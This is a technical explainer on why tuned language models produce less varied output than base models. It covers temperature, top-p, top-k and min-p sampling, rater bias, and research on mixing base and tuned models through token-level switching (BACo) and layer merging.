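For example, suppose a base model picks 7 in 15% of draws and each of the other ten numbers in 8.5%. With $\alpha/\beta=1$, tuning squares these shares and rescales them, so 7 rises to 24% and the others fall to 7.6% each. Sampling the tuned model at a temperature of 2 takes the square roots and rescales again, which restores the original shares exactly. With $\alpha/\beta=3$, the tuned model would pick 7 about half the time, and undoing that would require a temperature of 4.

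This works only for answers of one token, because samplers apply the temperature to each token separately. Suppose a base model begins half its stories with "Once" and half with "It". "Once" always leads to the same story, while "It" leads to ten equally likely stories. Squaring the probabilities of whole stories gives the "Once" story 91% and the other ten 9% between them. Sampling at a temperature of 2 then makes the first word "Once" 76% of the time, instead of the original 50%. No finite temperature would bring it down to 50%, because squaring made "Once" ten times as likely as "It", and raising the temperature only shrinks that ratio towards 1.

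Raising the temperature also weakens the preference for good answers. If one answer is a hundred times as likely as another only because it is better, a temperature of 2 makes it just ten times as likely.

Tuning can also change which answer is most likely, which a lower temperature can't do. SFT made "serendipity" Olmo 3.1's most common answer to a request for a word. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a similar case from stories. Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurring combination of the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's tuning data. A higher temperature would make such outputs less frequent, but it wouldn't restore the base model's most likely ones.

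### Are raters biased towards familiar text?

According to Skobelev and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found evidence that raters tended to favour answers to which base models assigned higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would learn this bias too, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the resulting mode collapse as a problem in the data and not purely in the algorithm.

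Answers that are equally correct can still differ in quality. The more likely answer may also be clearer or better organised, and raters could reasonably prefer it for that. In the poem contest, preference had almost no correlation with originality, whereas a strong bias towards the familiar should have produced a clearly negative one. The bias plausibly exists, but we can't tell from this evidence how large $\alpha/\beta$ is in real training.

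Preference tuning can narrow output without any such bias. Karouzos and colleagues cite GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) for the argument that reinforcement learning with this penalty optimizes toward a distribution with a single peak. The optimum formula suggests how that could happen. If two jokes are equally common in the base model, their rewards differ by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as common as the other, so a small difference in reward makes the other almost disappear. If the rewards are equal, the jokes keep their original proportions, so a joke that was rarer in the base model stays rarer, however good it is.

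The formula describes the ideal end point of RLHF or DPO. It doesn't cover SFT, where Olmo 3 lost most of the variety in its stories, or Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning, which used no penalty for moving away from an earlier model.

### Matching the entropy of random numbers

West and Potts tested whether base models chose better random numbers only because their probabilities were more spread out. They sampled the 8B models at temperatures of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. For each tuned model, they used the lowest temperature at which its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. In many cases the tuned model's entropy was then much higher. Every tuned model's numbers were still further from uniform than the base model's.

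Their explanation is that the higher temperature moved probability to tokens that weren't valid answers. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a tuned model gives 7 half the time and each of the other ten numbers 5% of the time, except for 0.1% of the probability, which is spread evenly over 100,000 irrelevant tokens. Each irrelevant token then has a probability of one in a hundred million. At a temperature of 2, that becomes one in ten thousand before rescaling, so the irrelevant tokens have a combined weight of 10, compared with 2.9 for all the numbers. After rescaling, 77% of the draws are irrelevant tokens.

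| Temperature | Draws that are numbers | Share of 7 among the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 32% |
| 2 | 23% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 15% |

The example also shows that the test is limited because irrelevant tokens count towards the total entropy. If the invented base model from earlier put all its probability on the numbers, its entropy would be about 3.4 bits. The tuned model has 6.4 bits at a temperature of 1.5, mostly from irrelevant tokens, so the procedure would stop there, with 7 still at 32%. At a temperature of 4, the relative probabilities of the valid numbers would match the base model's, but only about one draw in 180 would be a number. West and Potts therefore showed that matching the total entropy doesn't make tuned models equally random. A higher temperature might still have worked if they had also excluded the irrelevant tokens.

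### Rules for dropping tokens

Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a set total probability. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Programs often apply these rules after temperature scaling.

In the invented example at a temperature of 4, top-p at 0.9 would keep the eleven numbers and about 90,000 irrelevant tokens. Min-p at 0.05 would keep only the numbers, because each number is more than half as likely as 7, while each irrelevant token is about 1% as likely. The model would then choose numbers just as the base model does.

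Real tokens don't separate so neatly. Minh and colleagues proposed min-p in 2025 to get text that is both creative and coherent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch published a critique, *Min-p, max exaggeration*, the same year. Each sampling rule may work best at a different temperature, and Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that a comparison at one temperature can therefore make a good rule look bad. They varied both the temperature and each rule's own setting.

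One test had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct name a random US state. It compared the ordinary cutoff rules, top-k, top-p and min-p, with an ideal cutoff based on how many next tokens were valid at each step, but not which ones. With the ideal cutoff, the model could name every real state equally often and nothing else. The model had ranked every valid token above every invalid one, but the ordinary rules put the cutoff in the wrong place. For random numbers, even the ideal cutoff didn't immediately give high variety, which suggests that the ranking was partly wrong too.

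Stories are harder to test because nobody can list all the valid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried different next tokens at a given point in a text, let the model finish each version with its most likely words, and had a language model judge whether the result made sense. In one story by Qwen3.5-35B, they tested tokens as far down as the 80,000th most likely and found usable ones scattered among unusable ones. Loosening a sampling cutoff to include more good continuations therefore also lets in more nonsense.

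The table shows the most variety each rule produced while keeping at least 80% of the output valid. "Known valid tokens" means that for the first two steps the program used only tokens that had passed the judge, then sampled normally.

| Rule | Embedding distance | Word overlap (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Known valid tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
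| No rule | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Choosing just two tokens well added more variety than any of the three sampling rules. Min-p ranked above top-p but below the much older top-k, so the results support min-p modestly at best. Even this order is uncertain, because the results varied a lot around these averages, by about 0.11 to 0.15 for embedding distance.

### Why length makes it worse

A small loss of variety at each token adds up over a whole text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealised model that ranks every valid token above the invalid ones, with each token less likely than the one ranked just above it by a constant factor. If a text has $m$ places where more than one token would be valid, and nearly all the output has to be valid, the effective number of texts is at most about $1/2^m$ of the number possible.

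With two valid tokens at each of ten places, there are 1,024 valid texts. To keep 99% of whole texts valid, the model can make an error at only about one step in a thousand. Under the idealised shape, each token must then be only about 3% as likely as the token ranked just above it. The first valid token gets 97% of the probability and the second gets 3%, so the effective number of texts (the order-1 figure) is about 4. Raising the temperature would bring the probabilities of the two valid tokens closer together, but it would also make invalid tokens more likely.

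The proof depends on the assumed shape, which the researchers offer as a convenient approximation. A model that split its probability evenly between the valid tokens and gave the rest almost nothing would escape this trade-off. The researchers also measured the trade-off in Olmo 3 7B Instruct by calculating the exact probability of every list of two, three or four random digits at different temperatures. As the lists got longer, the model had to give up more variety to keep its output valid.

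None of this shows that tuning created the problem. The study covers 14 models and includes different training stages in one part, but it doesn't establish how much pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning each contribute. A base model may well have the same long tail of unusable tokens. It could do better because its good tokens have more even probabilities to begin with, so it doesn't need a high temperature.

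### Are matched settings fair?

Most comparisons use the same sampling settings for every model. Karouzos and colleagues did this, so they ran the Olmo 3 base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of its recommended 1.0.

Whether this favours the base or the tuned models depends on which setting it is compared with. In the invented number example, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the share of 7 from 15% to 20% in the base model and from 50% to 82% in the tuned model.

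| Temperature | Base, effective number | Tuned, effective number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 1.0 | 10.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Both at 0.6 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Base at 1.0, tuned at 0.6 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 7.2 |

Running both models at the same low temperature makes the gap look slightly smaller than it would with only the base model at 1.0, but much larger than it would with both at 1.0. Real stories may not follow these proportions, but we can't assume that matching the settings removes their effect. The low temperature may also have made the base model's stories worse, since it tends to encourage repetitive loops.

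Drawing more samples will also eventually turn up rare answers, without making nonsense more likely. In the invented example, it takes about 35 draws on average to see all eleven numbers from the base model and about 59 from the tuned model. The proportions stay the same, though, so extra draws don't make the numbers equally common.

Taking more samples can also bring the base model's quality closer to the tuned model's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model got 56% right with one attempt and 80% when Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers. The final Think model gained only 0.4 points from this voting, because its answers were nearly all the same and mostly right already. Every Olmo 3 model found the correct answer at least once in 16 attempts on 94% to 97% of the problems. A user with a way to recognise the correct answer could therefore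 do almost as well with the base model, but no such check exists for stories.

A better comparison is to run each model at a range of settings and measure how varied its answers are at each level of quality. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In a preliminary test at default settings, ten answers from the Llama base model included 8.1 different ones on average, compared with 2.6 for the tuned model. A reward model scored the base answers 1.28 for quality and the tuned answers 7.62.

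The researchers then varied the temperature and plotted variety against quality. "Coverage" is the area under the resulting curve, so a method scores well if it offers good combinations of variety and quality over a wide range. "Share of best" is the percentage of the best combinations from all the methods tested that came from a given method. The last row of the table shows a method that combines the two models.

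| Method | Coverage, wording | Coverage, meaning | Share of best, wording | Share of best, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, all temperatures | 0.098 | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Tuned, all temperatures | 0.269 | 0.104 | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Both models combined | 0.445 | 0.360 | 24.9% | 40.5% |

Changing the tuned model's temperature gave a useful range of wording but hardly any more range of meaning than the base model offered. Even the 49% for wording is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues attribute it to high temperatures, at which the model writes long, poor text that counts as varied. However, the quality scores probably disadvantage the base model. One of the two is based on how likely the tuned model would be to write the same text, so a good story in an unusual style would score badly.

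### Switching between the models

The combined method, which Wang and colleagues call BACo, runs both models at once and chooses one of them to write each token. The simplest version uses the base model when the probability of its most likely token is below a set threshold, since several continuations may then be reasonable, and the tuned model otherwise. The best version also uses the tuned model whenever that model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting. The program switches models only between whole words. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text.

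The method needs no training. Four expert annotators compared its answers with the tuned model's on two sets of open-ended requests. They judged the method's answers more varied 79% of the time on the first set and 64% on the second, and more creative 80% and 62% of the time. They also rated their quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 on the first set and 3.83 against 3.44 on the second.

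The quality result is surprising because the two methods had almost the same automatic quality score, 5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the tuned model. The tuned model had scored 7.62 in the preliminary test at its default settings. Some of the requests differed between the tests, but the lower score may mean that the annotators saw the tuned model at a raised temperature. If so, the result shows that mixing in the base model is a better way to add variety than raising the temperature, but not that the mixture writes better than the tuned model does at its default settings.

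Wang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of model at each token matters. On NoveltyBench, a set of requests with many possible answers, their best version had an overall coverage of 0.474. Choosing the model at random reached 0.451, better than all their other versions. Random choice did much worse on some measures of meaning, and its share of the best combinations was 22% compared with 31%. Still, most of the gain in coverage seems to come from mixing in the base model.

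The second model has to be a base model. Pairing two tuned models gave a coverage of only 0.014. That is lower than the 0.200 for one tuned model at different temperatures, so the figure partly reflects how little changes when a program switches between two similar models. But it rules out the idea that switching alone creates the variety.

The base model contributed most near the beginning of a text and less as it went on. A story introduces its characters and setting early, so a different choice there can change the rest of the story. This fits the evidence from story training that tuning narrows what the model writes about. But the pattern comes partly from the method's rule, because the base model writes when it is uncertain, and uncertainty is usually higher at the start. Letting the base model write too much of the text also caused some answers to end too soon.

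### Joining their layers

A base model and its tuned version process text through the same number of stacked layers. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, joined the lower layers of a tuned model, nearest the input, to the upper layers of its base model. They tried every dividing point in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5. Each merged model wrote ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in four tasks, including stories from WritingPrompts.

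Outputs generally differed more in meaning when more of a merged model's layers came from the base model. Almost all the merged models produced outputs with more varied meanings than the tuned model did. Some also produced more varied wording than either original model. For Llama 2 stories, this happened at 25 of the 31 dividing points.

Sumita and colleagues expected variety of wording to depend more on the lower layers and variety of meaning more on the upper ones. To check this, they reversed the order, putting the base model's layers at the bottom. For Llama 2, wording was then significantly less varied at 27 to 30 of the 31 dividing points, depending on the task. But meaning again became more varied as the base model supplied more layers. The order clearly affected the wording, while the results for meaning could mostly reflect the number of base-model layers, regardless of their position.

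The extra variety of wording could also come from damage, because the joined layers had never trained together and might produce odd word choices. The researchers measured quality for translation and summarisation, but not for the stories. On those two tasks, they also tried temperatures from 0 to 2. Quality held up fairly well to a temperature of 1 and then fell sharply. The merged Llama 2 models offered better combinations of quality and variety than either original model did at any of those temperatures. The merged Qwen 2.5 models did no better than the base model on variety of meaning.

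The Qwen comparison is weak evidence about tuning, since the tuned model did worse than its base model on both tasks. Sumita and colleagues think this is because they gave every model plain text, without a chat template. Their merged models also inherit upper layers that never went through safety training, so they recommend testing the models for safety before use. Both merging and BACo need the base model, so outsiders can't apply either to the leading closed models.
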